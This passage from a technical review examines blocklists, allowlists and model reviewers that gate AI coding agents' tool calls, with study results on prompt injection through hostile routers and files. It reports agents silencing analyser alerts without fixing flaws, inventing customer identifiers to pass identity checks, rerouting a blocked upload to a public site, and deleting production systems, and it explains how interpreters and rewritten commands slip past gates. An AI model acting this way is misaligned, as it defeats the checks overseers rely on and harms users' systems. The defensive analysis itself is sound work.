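Many weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no recognisable pattern in the code's text, so the analysers rarely raised alerts. On BaxBench they flagged 32% of the exploitable applications and 36% of the others, which makes an alert useless as a reason to refuse an application. The most common alert there was about the network address the server listened on, which the task required. On RiskyPy the analysers missed few insecure programs because of how the benchmark's creators chose the tasks, but a gate that refused every flagged program would also refuse most of the secure ones. The RiskyPy figures are rough because a language model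 labelled which programs were secure. When two engineers labelled 50 of the programs, they agreed with each other on only 66%.

Analysers also disagree about the same code. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL reported 37 kinds of weakness in a collection of generated C and C++ code, while Snyk Code reported 10. *PurpCode* (2025) describes a program in which CodeQL flagged a minor problem with a variable but missed a flaw that could exhaust the computer's resources. Another analyser, CodeGuru, caught that flaw.

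An agent can also respond to an alert by rewriting the code until the alert disappears, without fixing the flaw. Lunghi and colleagues fed alerts back to the models in several ways. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the separate security check found a significant improvement in only 2. The alerts did help in some cases, and one method raised DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. On BaxBench, however, the models removed the required network address in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave the task priority over the alert.

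### Rules from past attacks

Blocklist authors can also start from past attacks. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) traces each pattern to a past incident or a known type of attack. One pattern blocks commands that download a script and run it immediately, a technique Madatha links to the 2021 attack on the software-testing service Codecov. Others block changes to the settings that start programs automatically, a precaution Madatha links to the 2024 backdoor in the compression software xz-utils.

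These rules caught all 20 test strings, but Madatha wrote the strings to match the rules and stresses that the result doesn't measure how well they work in the field. Like lists of known malicious packages, such rules guard against repeats of attacks that someone has already analysed.

A rule-based firewall checks tool calls of every kind, including database queries and web requests, against a set of patterns. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that extracts all the text from a call, including deeply nested parts, and compares it with 22 patterns. It stopped all 48 attacks in the paper's test, but those attacks came from documented techniques of the kind the patterns cover, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall may miss new variants. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, stopping all 48 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%.

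Disguised commands are another problem, because the shell offers many ways to write the same instruction. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that rewrites a command into plainer forms before comparing it with 170 rules. Seven detectors also look for dangerous sequences, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it out. The system gave the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 scenarios, and in about 93% of those with disguised commands. However, Yang had patched the rules before this test and does not present it as a test on unseen cases.

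*AgentTrust*, a second paper by Yang (2026), tested rules on a separate collection of cases and found that they were right only 48% of the time. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which raised accuracy to 56%. The gain came from actions that rules can recognise by their text. Accuracy stayed at 29% for databases, 59% for monitoring and 50% for the software supply chain, where harmful and harmless actions can look the same.

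Yang calls this a "negative proof" that rules cannot handle such cases, but it is one author's measurement. The collection tested consists mainly of attacks that depend on intent, so the 48% doesn't estimate how rules would perform in ordinary use. The reasoning is sound, though, because a rule that sees only the command cannot distinguish a harmless `git push` from an identical one that leaks code. A model that judges the action in context may be able to tell them apart.

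### When rules stop harmless work

Rules that describe a specific attack can block very few harmless actions. Yuan and colleagues' firewall flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries whose ordinary "or" conditions resembled an attack. In *Parallax* (2026), the rules and simple heuristics blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. The same system blocked 18 of the 50 when it also applied a trained classifier to every type of action.

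Broader rules can be much less accurate. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports that when fixed rules checked the actions of agents doing radiology tasks, only 71 of the 196 refusals (36%) were justified. One rule caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary refusals. It rejected statements about the status of the work if no check existed for them.

The share of refusals that were justified ranged from 11% to 73% across six agent models under the same rules, so a developer who changes the model may need to test the rules again. A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified refusal. These counts include runs in which a language model also checked the actions. In some of the 41 episodes, the agent had deleted only the statement that the rule caught and resubmitted the misleading content.

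Developers can look for overly strict rules before deploying them. *NOMOS* (2026) replays a set of rules over recorded runs in which an agent without a gate completed its task, and counts the calls the rules would have refused. In a simulated airline, a rule requiring confirmation before a booking would have refused 5 of 6 bookings in successful runs. An early rule for a telecom company would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, and its developers repaired it. The rules might have allowed some of these calls on a second attempt, after the agent asked for confirmation, so the counts measure interruptions rather than failed tasks.

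### Acts that should never happen

Blocklists are fast, need little computing power and are easy to explain. The firewall in *AEGIS* added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, whereas a language model commonly takes a second or more to respond. When a rule blocks a call, the log can show which rule did so, and a developer can read, test and correct it. The developer can also add a rule soon after an incident, without retraining a model.

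Blocklists are most useful for a short list of acts that no task should require. In *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026), a few hard rules run first and block acts such as destructive commands that nobody has authorised. Less certain matches go to a model as evidence for its decision. *ClawGuard* (2026) checks commands, files and network destinations against separate lists and applies the strictest result, so a permitted command cannot open a prohibited file if the gate recognises the file in the call.

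In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, also considers a short list of prohibitions a reasonable first step for a new team. For an agent with a terminal, though, he would write the policy as an allowlist, because the agent will always find a command that a blocklist's author did not think to forbid.

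A blocklist works best against acts that are always harmful, that few commands can perform, and that ordinary work rarely resembles. The developer's rule against `rm -rf` meets none of these conditions. A narrower rule against deleting the user's home folder would have let the agent clear the old build files. The agent could still delete the folder in other ways, but the rule would catch the most familiar form of a disastrous mistake.

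## How well do allowlists of commands and tools hold?

An allowlist does not have the gaps that Chen and Lin found in blocklists. Under default deny, the gate refuses a command that nobody thought of, and a harmful action gets through only if it matches an entry. The protection therefore depends on how much each entry covers. An entry can be as coarse as a whole tool or as fine as a single email address in one field of one tool:

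| Entry | Example | What a match establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The shell tool | Which tool the agent will use | Every command and argument |
| Command prefix | Anything that starts with `git` | Which program will start | The program's options and effects |
| Argument value | One recipient for the email tool | That the value is familiar | The reason for using it, and the rest of the call |
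| Network destination | The JavaScript package registry | Which server the command names | What the command sends or fetches |

### Tool names

LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* describes a gate with the coarsest kind of entry, a tool name. LiteLLM is a router, a program that forwards requests from agents to the companies that run the models. Its gate can check the tool calls in a model's reply before the agent receives them. Each rule marks a tool "allow" or "deny", and a default action covers every tool without a rule. In the documentation's example, the default is deny and the weather tool has no rule, so the gate blocks the call when a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. Depending on the settings, the user gets either an error message or a rewritten reply explaining that the assistant cannot fetch live weather.

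Allowlisting tools by name is enough for tools that do one thing. A developer risks little by allowing every call to a weather tool, because it cannot delete a folder. But a shell tool can do almost anything the user can, so a list that allows every call to it barely restricts the agent. LiteLLM's sample configuration allows the shell tool and denies the tool for reading files, but Chen and Lin count roughly 200 ordinary commands that an agent with a shell can use to read the same files.

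The sample also allows every tool whose name starts with `mcp__github_`. This wildcard covers tools that change a repository as well as tools that only read issues, and it covers any tool that a later version of the plugin adds. Tool names come from the plugin, so the entry is only as trustworthy as the plugin, which someone has to verify separately.

### Command prefixes and interpreters

Terminal agents divide the shell tool further, by the opening words of the command. An entry for `git status` lets the agent see which files have changed. Shortening it to `git` also allows `git push` and `git reset --hard`. Even a long prefix usually leaves the options at the end of the command unrestricted, so allowing a program that searches files may also allow an option that deletes them. The multi-purpose commands that get past blocklists are a problem for allowlists too, because a developer who lists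 one for a single purpose also allows its other uses. Allowlist checks in widely used coding tools have also failed because of faulty parsing or an altered environment.

A language interpreter is the extreme case. It reads the text of a program and carries out the instructions, so permission to run the interpreter is permission to run any program. Suppose the allowlist admits every command that starts with `python`:

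1. The gate compares the first word of the proposed command with the entry and finds a match.
2. The rest of the command contains a Python program or names a file that holds one. The entry sets no condition on this part.
3. The interpreter runs the program with the user's own permissions. A Python program can delete files, contact other computers and start other programs, including those on the blocklist.
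4. The gate received only the command that started the interpreter, so its rule against `rm -rf` has no effect on what the program does next.

When an allowlist includes an interpreter, the agent decides what that entry allows, because it writes the program that the interpreter runs. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a single machine can imitate any other if given a description of it. An interpreter is a practical version of this universal machine, so allowing one brings back the whole problem of telling safe programs from unsafe ones.

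A developer can narrow an allowlist entry to a single script, but this helps only if the agent cannot change the script or any code it loads. An entry for `npm test` fails this condition because the tests run the patch the agent has just written.

### How broad the entries are in practice

Broad allowlist entries are common. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. It also reports that the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

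Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had opened up the whole shell. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about half of them had, which would be 24% of all active users. Both readings imply that hand-written allowlists often amount to default permit.

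Allowlists tend to widen as users correct them, partly because users quickly fix a missing permission, as Saltzer and Schroeder expected. An overly broad permission never interrupts their work, so nobody has a reason to look at it again. A developer tired of approving one-off Python scripts can end the prompts with a single entry for `python`, while narrower entries would stop matching as soon as the agent wrote a new script.

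Many users go further and switch the prompts off. In the same data, 62% of users had used bypassPermissions mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypassPermissions mode. Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default. They don't measure how often a broad entry let a damaging command through.

In auto mode, the classifier checks such commands even if a broad rule allows them, but narrower rules still let commands run without that check. The broad rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

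### Values from harmless runs

A finer entry names the values that an argument may take, such as the people to whom an agent may send email. Instead of writing such entries by hand, Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, collect them from records of earlier runs. Their gate is designed to stop prompt injection. It checks only calls that have an outside effect, such as sending a message or making a payment, and works in four steps:

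1. The agent labels each argument with its source, which may be the user's request or the output of an earlier tool call. The gate also has a fixed list of tools whose output outsiders can influence, such as the tool that reads incoming email.
2. A classifier looks at where the arguments came from and which calls preceded this one. It does not interpret the text of the emails or files. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
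3. If the call is ambiguous, the gate checks its sensitive values against an allowlist. Each entry combines a tool, an argument and a value that occurred together in a harmless run. The gate admits the call if the values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
4. A language model judges the calls that remain, by comparing them with what the user asked for.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill described in a file that an outsider may have written. The classifier marks the payment as ambiguous because the account number comes from that file, and the allowlist doesn't cover it because the number is new. The payment therefore goes to the model, which can take into account that the user asked for it. If the user instead pays a supplier whose account number is in a trusted address book and has appeared in earlier harmless runs, the allowlist can admit the payment without the model.

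The allowlist admits calls with familiar values without further review and passes the others on for judgement instead of blocking them, so an unfamiliar value does not stop the work.

Sequeira and colleagues keep lists for 16 of the 21 kinds of argument they consider sensitive, including recipients, bank accounts, passwords and file references. They exclude message bodies, file contents and web addresses because these change on every call, so a list of past values would almost never match. They exclude payment amounts and one-time passwords for a similar reason. If an ambiguous call has only excluded kinds of argument, it goes to the model.

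This limits what a value list can do for a coding agent. The most important arguments in the date-parsing example are the content of the patch and the text of the shell commands, and both are free text. A developer could list the repositories the agent may push to, but can't usefully list the code it may push.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Sequeira and colleagues tested two versions of the classifier. One is a statistical model trained on labelled runs. The other combines 11 hand-written tests, such as whether every sensitive value appears word for word in the user's request. A search through past runs finds which combinations of test results occur only in harmless calls, only in attacks, or in both. The first layer of the rule version is default permit, meaning it admits any call that matches none of these combinations.

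Their own benchmark contains 5,380 recorded runs by seven agents, of which 2,081 are successful attacks. They also used 670 runs on tasks from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The table shows the share of harmless runs that the complete gate allowed, followed by the share of attacks that it blocked:

| Runs used to build the gate | Runs used to test it | Trained version | Rule version |
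|---|---|---|---|
| Part of their own benchmark | The rest of it | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| All of their own benchmark | Existing tasks | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| Part of the existing tasks | The rest of them | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
| All of the existing tasks | The same runs | Not tested | 95.1% / 94.3% |

(For the third row, the trained version also received a tenth of the runs from the new benchmark, because the existing tasks provided too few harmless ones.)

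The figures in the last row are the ones in the paper's abstract. They are the least informative about new work because the gate had already processed every run in the test. On separate runs of the same tasks, the rule version blocked 13% of the harmless runs instead of 5%. When Sequeira and colleagues built the gate on one benchmark and tested it on the other, false blocks rose to 21% for the rules and 36% for the trained version. The attack figures fell much less. When a gate learns what is normal from past runs, the main effect of unfamiliar work seems to be more false blocks.

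Part of the difference comes from how users phrase their requests. Users in the new benchmark usually state at least one sensitive detail themselves, while those in the existing tasks leave all of them to a file or message, as in "read this file and pay the bill". Sequeira and colleagues consider the new style more realistic, but a developer who asks an agent to fix the problem in a bug report also leaves most of the details to someone else's text.

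The GitHub agent, which comes closest to a coding agent, did worse than average on the new benchmark. The trained version allowed 91.8% of the agent's harmless runs. The rule version allowed 85.0% and missed 15.5% of the attacks. Many of this agent's legitimate actions use values from the text of an issue, where an attacker would also put malicious ones.

The allowlist made only a minority of the gate's decisions, settling 0.8% of actions in the trained version and 15.0% in the rule version, while the model judged 3.1% and 31.0%, respectively. These percentages don't measure how often the allowlist's decisions were right.

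A more basic weakness of a value list used alone is that it can't distinguish a legitimate call from an injected one that uses the same value. In one set of test tasks, users sometimes ask the agent to email a colleague named Lily. In others, the user asks for something unrelated, and an injected instruction tells the agent to email Lily a message the attacker wrote. If Lily's address is on the allowlist, the attack succeeds, and if it isn't, the legitimate emails fail. Agent-Sentry passes the injected call to the model because the address came from an untrusted source, and the model finds that the user didn't request an email.

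Sequeira and colleagues use this example to explain the results of Progent, an earlier system that restricts tool calls through written policies. On their benchmark, Progent blocked 97.7% of the attacks but allowed only 69.2% of the harmless runs. On the existing tasks, it blocked 88.4% of the attacks and allowed 93.7% of the harmless runs. How Progent ranks against the system Sequeira and colleagues built therefore depends heavily on the test, and they also designed one of the tests.

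Rewording an attack makes little difference when the gate checks sources. The block rate stayed between 90.8% and 92.3% when Sequeira and colleagues delivered the malicious instructions in three styles. But the gate depends on the agent to report where each value came from, and an attacker may be able to influence that report. Checking some of the labels against the source text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An attacker can also put a false account number in an ordinary-looking invoice, which Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge their model will not reliably detect.

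### Network destinations

A destination allowlist specifies which servers an agent may contact. It can prevent the agent from fetching a program from an unknown site or sending private files there, whatever the agent's reason for trying.

The entry covers everything on the server, though. Anyone can publish a package in the JavaScript registry, so an entry for the registry admits hostile packages along with the date library unless another list names the permitted packages. Many servers also accept uploads. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The auto mode classifier blocked the attempt. A list of allowed domains would also have blocked it if the site was not on the list, but a team that keeps its own code on such a site can't block the whole domain, so it needs a narrower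 entry that names its account or repository.

A rule that matches text also misses destinations that are not in the text. Commands such as `npm install` and `git push` commonly take the server's address from a settings file, and a program the agent has written can contact a server not named in the command. An operating system can close this gap by applying a destination list to the connections themselves.

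### A list compared with model reviewers

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, compared a list of domains and packages with model reviewers. The attacker in their study controls a router between the agent and the model, and so can read every message and change the model's reply, for example by adding a tool call. They cite a survey of 428 commodity routers, 9 of which inserted malicious tool calls.

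Fu and colleagues wrote 400 harmful tool calls by hand, 100 for each of four aims: running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and attacking the software supply chain. They then replayed recorded runs of three real software-repair tasks and inserted one of the calls at a random point in the first 15 turns of each run. They tested four degrees of disguise, with 1,200 attempts at each. The crudest replaced the model's whole reply with the harmful call, and the most thorough generated a new reply in which the call appeared to be part of the task.

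Fu and colleagues set Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode to act without asking for confirmation. Without additional checks, the agents carried out all the injected calls. Claude Code also stopped none of the calls in four of its permission modes, which did not include Manual mode.

They then gave Claude Code one of two kinds of gate. The allowlist gate extracts the domains from web addresses in a command and the package names from installation commands. It admits the call only if all of them are on the list. The other gate sends the call to a separate model, along with a summary of the task and the most recent actions. Adding up the published counts for all four degrees of disguise gives these totals:

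| Gate | Injected calls stopped, out of 4,800 | Harmless calls stopped | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 1,690 (35%) | 1,034 | 38% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2,611 (54%) | 556 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,331 (49%) | 724 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2,221 (46%) | 308 | 12% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 2,129 (44%) | 2,038 | 49% |

The last column shows how far a developer could trust a refusal. It is not a false-block rate, because it leaves out the harmless calls that each gate admitted. More than a third of the allowlist's refusals were wrong, compared with about an eighth for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about half for Kimi-2.7 Code. Three of the models made fewer unnecessary refusals than the allowlist, and the fourth made nearly twice as many.

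The allowlist stopped between 30.8% and 44.1% of the injected calls, depending on the disguise, and the reviewers stopped between 39.1% and 64.4%. In one of the four conditions, the allowlist stopped more injected calls than two of the four reviewers did. All four reviewers did worse against the most thorough disguise than against the crudest. The allowlist checks only domains and packages, so the explanation around a call should not affect it, and the variation in its results probably comes from some other feature of the experiment.

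Of the 400 harmful calls, 123 were outside the list's scope because they created or edited a file instead of running a command. One of these added a timing bug to a file cache, and its code named no suspicious domain or package. The list could have checked at most the other 277 calls (69%), and some of those contained no domain or package name.

The two kinds of gate probably catch different attacks. A reviewer might notice the bug in the file cache, while a list can stop an unfamiliar package even if the explanation for installing it is persuasive. Fu and colleagues report only totals, so their study does not show which injections one gate caught and the other missed. Against the crudest disguise, the list stopped 419 of the 1,200 calls and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped 773. Using both could have stopped from 64% of the calls, if the model caught every call the list did, to 99%, if they never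 caught the same call.

The list adds much less overhead. Fu and colleagues call its overhead negligible but do not report the reviewers' overhead. In Sequeira and colleagues' tests, which used different hardware and a different task, the model took an average of 1.2 seconds per call, while the trained classifier and the value list together took less than 10 milliseconds per run.

A list on the developer's own computer also works without contacting a model, so a hostile router cannot change its decision. Claude Code's auto mode sent its review requests through the same router as everything else, and the review stopped none of the injected calls. Fu and colleagues avoided this in their comparison by connecting the reviewers directly to the model providers. LiteLLM's tool rules run inside the router, where they can restrict a misbehaving model but cannot protect against an attacker who controls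 the router. In March 2026, according to a report that Fu and colleagues cite, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared in the public Python package index and stole users' credentials.

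## When is it worth refusing everything unlisted?

Whether default deny is worthwhile depends on how often unlisted items are harmful, and on how bad it is to run a harmful item compared with blocking a safe one. A short calculation gives the break-even point, and measurements of working agents show how far to trust that calculation.

### The break-even point

Suppose the gate meets an unlisted item, such as the installation of the date library. Three quantities matter:

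- q is the chance that the item is harmful.
- H is the loss if a harmful item runs.
- B is the benefit lost if the gate refuses a harmless item.

If the gate admits the item, the expected loss is qH. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1 − q)B, because refusing a harmful item costs nothing. Refusing is better when (1 − q)B is less than qH, which rearranges to:

q > B/(B + H)

If running a harmful item is as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing everything unlisted is worth it when more than half of unlisted items are harmful. If running a harmful item is 1,000 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1 in 1,001.

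The gate can also ask a reviewer, either a person or a model. The reviewer catches a share d of harmful items, refuses a share f of harmless ones, and costs r each time. The expected loss is then:

q(1 − d)H + (1 − q)fB + r

The first term covers the harm that the reviewer misses, the second the harmless work that the reviewer refuses. With q = 0.001, H = 1,000 and B = 1, the options compare as follows:

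| Decision | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | 0.001 × 1,000 | 1.000 |
| Refuse | 0.999 × 1 | 0.999 |
| Ask a person (d = 0.136, f = 0, r = 0.05) | 0.864 + 0 + 0.05 | 0.914 |
| Ask a classifier (d = 0.89, f = 0.004, r = 0.01) | 0.110 + 0.004 + 0.01 | 0.124 |

This value of q is almost exactly at the break-even point, so admitting and refusing lead to nearly the same loss. Asking the person is only slightly better than either. If each question added more than 0.135 to the loss, instead of 0.05, refusing everything would be better than asking.

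With the other inputs fixed, asking the person beats both admitting and refusing all unlisted items only if the share that is harmful is between about 1 in 2,700 and 1 in 910. For the classifier, the range is about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 113. Below each range, admitting everything unlisted is better, and above it, refusing everything unlisted is better.

The size of the possible loss matters just as much. Here q stays at 0.001 and only H changes:

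| H | Admit | Refuse | Ask a person | Ask a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.999 | 0.136 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.124 |
| 10,000 | 10.000 | 0.999 | 8.690 | 1.114 |

In the last row, refusing everything unlisted beats even the classifier. A developer might therefore refuse unlisted commands on a machine that can reach customer data, but use a classifier to screen them on a test machine.

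The values of q, H, B, both values of r, and f = 0 for the person are assumptions. The two catch rates come from a study in which Anthropic showed dangerous commands to paid testers and to its classifier. The classifier's f comes from a separate test on 10,000 real requests inside the company, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). No single test has measured both the classifier's d and its f, so 0.124 is an illustration. The person's f is probably above zero. Users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and if every rejection were a mistake, the person's expected loss would rise to 0.944.

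### What restrictions cost a coding agent

B is hard to estimate because a refused command may cost the agent a few seconds or the whole task. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the effect on 12 coding agents, each a model paired with the program that runs it. The agents attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of jobs done through a terminal, three times under each of three policies. The operating system enforced the policies, and nobody told the agents about them. Averaging the published success rates of the 12 agents gives:

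| Policy | Restrictions | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 74% |
| Non-root | No administrator rights | 61% |
| NIST-derived high | Also a default-deny network allowlist of 205 domains, read-only system folders and tighter limits on privileges | 59% |

Most of the loss appeared when the agents lost administrator rights, before the network allowlist applied. Each step's share of the loss depends on the order of the steps, because an ordinary user usually cannot change system folders, so making them read-only afterwards blocks little more. Even so, a long general-purpose list of allowed domains seems to have added little to the loss for these agents.

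The list was not tailored to the tasks and omitted 21 of the 30 domains used in the benchmark's own solutions, but only one task became impossible for that reason alone. In the other cases, an agent could get an equivalent file from a permitted server. The list included GitHub and the main package registries, so it also left an attacker many options. Davidovich and colleagues measured how the policies affected agents' ability to complete tasks, but not how many attacks the policies stop.

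The strictest policy affected agents differently. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points and its cost rose by 16%. With only three attempts per task, small differences between agents mean little.

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six required changes to protected folders, and the seventh needed a dataset from a blocked site. On the remaining 82, the agents scored 2.4 to 13.5 points lower. They rarely gave up early. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

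The success rate alone can miss much of a policy's cost. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per policy on a task that involves compiling a large program. Its success rate stayed at about 84%, but the median cost of a run nearly tripled. When the policy blocked the usual approach, the agent typically rebuilt the tools it needed from source.

A developer can predict which tasks the new policy will hurt most by replaying known solutions under it. Average success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a different solution.

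The study counts blocked actions and does not report a violation rate. Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records (33%) had at least one blocked action. Many of these runs involved no attempt to break a rule, because the agents did not know the rules and a package installer may contact a blocked server repeatedly without being told to.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

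An allowlist blocks little useful work if its author can foresee which actions a task will need. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model read each user's request and list the permitted tools before the agent started. On the 97 short tasks of AgentDojo, agents completed at most two fewer tasks with the list than without it. On 20 longer tasks, three of the four models tested did worse with the list than without restrictions, and the fourth did equally well.

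Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found far larger losses. They wrote 60 tasks about shopping, GitHub and daily life in which the agent discovers necessary steps only along the way, for example because a checkout page asks it to log in first. Nobody attacked the agent in this part of the test. GPT-4o completed:

- 32 of the 60 tasks with no gate
- 5 with a list of tools chosen at the start
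- 4 with Progent, which updates its permissions as the task proceeds
- none with CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance by turning the request into a program

The initial tool list usually blocked tools that looked irrelevant to the request but became necessary later. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, which helps explain why a tool list does so little harm there. The result is limited because GPT-4o is an old model and the researchers told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so nobody could correct a bad list during the task.

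Fixing a failing test is often a task of this kind. The developer may not know that the patch needs a date library until the agent has read the code, so an allowlist written before then would leave the library out.

More specific entries can reduce the loss. A model writing a list of whole tools tends to withhold the email tool, because allowing it would permit any message to anyone. Tiffany and colleagues' system, Sapien, can permit replies to one sender only. It can also leave part of a policy blank until the agent has read the to-do list that the user mentioned. On the 20 longer tasks, run with four models, agents under Sapien succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 for unrestricted agents. But Sapien raised the average time per task from 548 to 679 seconds on the full set of 108 longer tasks.

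### What an agent does after a refusal

In the model, a refusal is final, but an agent usually tries something else. On the longer tasks in Tiffany and colleagues' tests, agents resolved 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On the short tasks, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 task runs with a refusal failed. Most of those refusals blocked the one action the user had asked for, such as changing a scheduled payment, and there was no other way to do it. B is therefore close to zero when a substitute is available and as large as the whole task when it is not.

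An agent may replace a refused action with a worse one. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that explains each refusal and lets the agent revise its proposal. The agents, two small open models serving simulated airline and retail customers, often invented customer identifiers to get past a required identity check. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, and the gated designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

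This failure is partly due to the test's design, because the gate accepted the agent's last proposal after three failed attempts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates the certainty of the finding "Very Low" because no one has independently replicated it. But the mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic saw the same pattern when Claude turned to a public site after an internal upload failed. An agent's next proposal after a refusal may be more likely to be harmful than the one refused.

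### Attackers choose among the unlisted items

A developer could estimate q by checking a sample of past unlisted items, but an attacker can make that estimate out of date. In the invented example of 100 tool calls, 3 of the 23 unlisted calls were harmful, so q was 13%. Suppose an attacker reads the blocklist and rewrites the 6 blocked calls so that they no longer match it. Then 9 of 29 unlisted calls are harmful, and q is 31%. If H is four times B, the threshold is 20%, so the right default changes from admitting to refusing even though the agent's ordinary work hasn't changed.

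One response is to vary q by situation, since a command the agent proposes before reading anything from outside carries less risk than the same command after reading a stranger's bug report. Another is to stop estimating q and assume the worst, as Tiffany and colleagues did. They assumed an attacker already controlled the agent, then asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

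Under that assumption, the list of whole tools ruled out between 83% and 87% of attacks on the short tasks. It ruled out only 22% to 35% on the longer tasks, because the researchers had chosen goals that an attacker could reach with the tools the task needed. Sapien's finer policies ruled out 93% to 95% on the short tasks and 62% to 85% on the longer ones. For example, if a user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, Sapien can require the agent to read the transactions first and then pay only a sender and amount that appear in them.

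### Losses too rare to average

H is an average, so a few disasters can dominate it. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmful items do 10 units of harm each and the last does 1,000,000. The average is about 1,010, but a developer who has seen 30 incidents has only a 3% chance of having seen one of the worst kind. That developer would probably set H at 10 from experience. With B = 1, the threshold for refusing would then be 9% instead of about 0.1%.

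A Japanese trade article, @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, recounts how an agent fixing a minor bug in an Amazon cloud service deleted the production environment to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage in one region. In another case, an agent erased a company's production database although the user had told it eleven times to change nothing. These cases show that H can be very large, but they don't show how often such losses happen.

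Expected loss treats a small chance of ruin like a modest certain loss, but a company that could not survive the ruin has good reason to give it more weight. This favours refusing a few kinds of action even when allowing them has the lower expected loss. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with its classifier running.

Small risks also add up. If q is 0.001 and the gate admits 1,000 unlisted items, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 63%. *RATION* (2026) describes a gate that keeps a running total for each task and can cap, for instance, the number of calls that write data or execute something. A gate that judges each call separately has no such limit.

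### Users who switch the gate off

The calculation assumes that developers keep the screening on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the product's earlier defaults, which required approval for every file write and shell command, "purposefully conservative" and says that some developers bypassed the checks altogether. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks too.

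A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, which suggests that this is common. But the figure predates auto mode becoming the default, and it covers checks that prompt the user for approval rather than refuse outright. Anthropic also does not report how many of the sessions ran on isolated machines, where bypassing the checks does less harm.

Even a little bypassing can reverse the choice of default. If users switch the gate off for a share s of unlisted items, the expected loss from refusing becomes:

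(1 − s)(1 − q)B + sqH

With H = 10,000, refusing had a slightly lower expected loss than the classifier, 0.999 against 1.114. That advantage disappears once s exceeds about 1.3%. When s is 25%, the expected loss from refusing is about 3.2, nearly three times the classifier's. This comparison favors the classifier by assuming that nobody switches it off, but users have less reason to do so if it rarely interrupts them.

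Even a low error rate can cause frequent interruptions. If a classifier wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless calls and its mistakes are independent, about a third of sessions with 100 harmless calls will contain at least one wrong refusal. Claude Code therefore returns to asking for manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, which keeps some screening in place.

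## How are plugins and packages verified before they are allowed?

Packages and plugins exist before an agent asks for them, so someone can examine them in advance, which isn't possible for a patch the agent has just written. Some checks establish a file's identity and origin, and others look for evidence of what it does.

### Identity, origin and behaviour

A cryptographic hash shows that a file contains exactly the bytes that someone recorded earlier. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key released those bytes. A provenance record identifies the source code and build service that produced the file, and a signature from the build service makes the record hard to forge. Evidence about the file's behaviour has to come from a review, scan or test run, and it is always partial because a reviewer can miss things, a scanner checks only for certain signs, and a test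 covers only what happened during that run.

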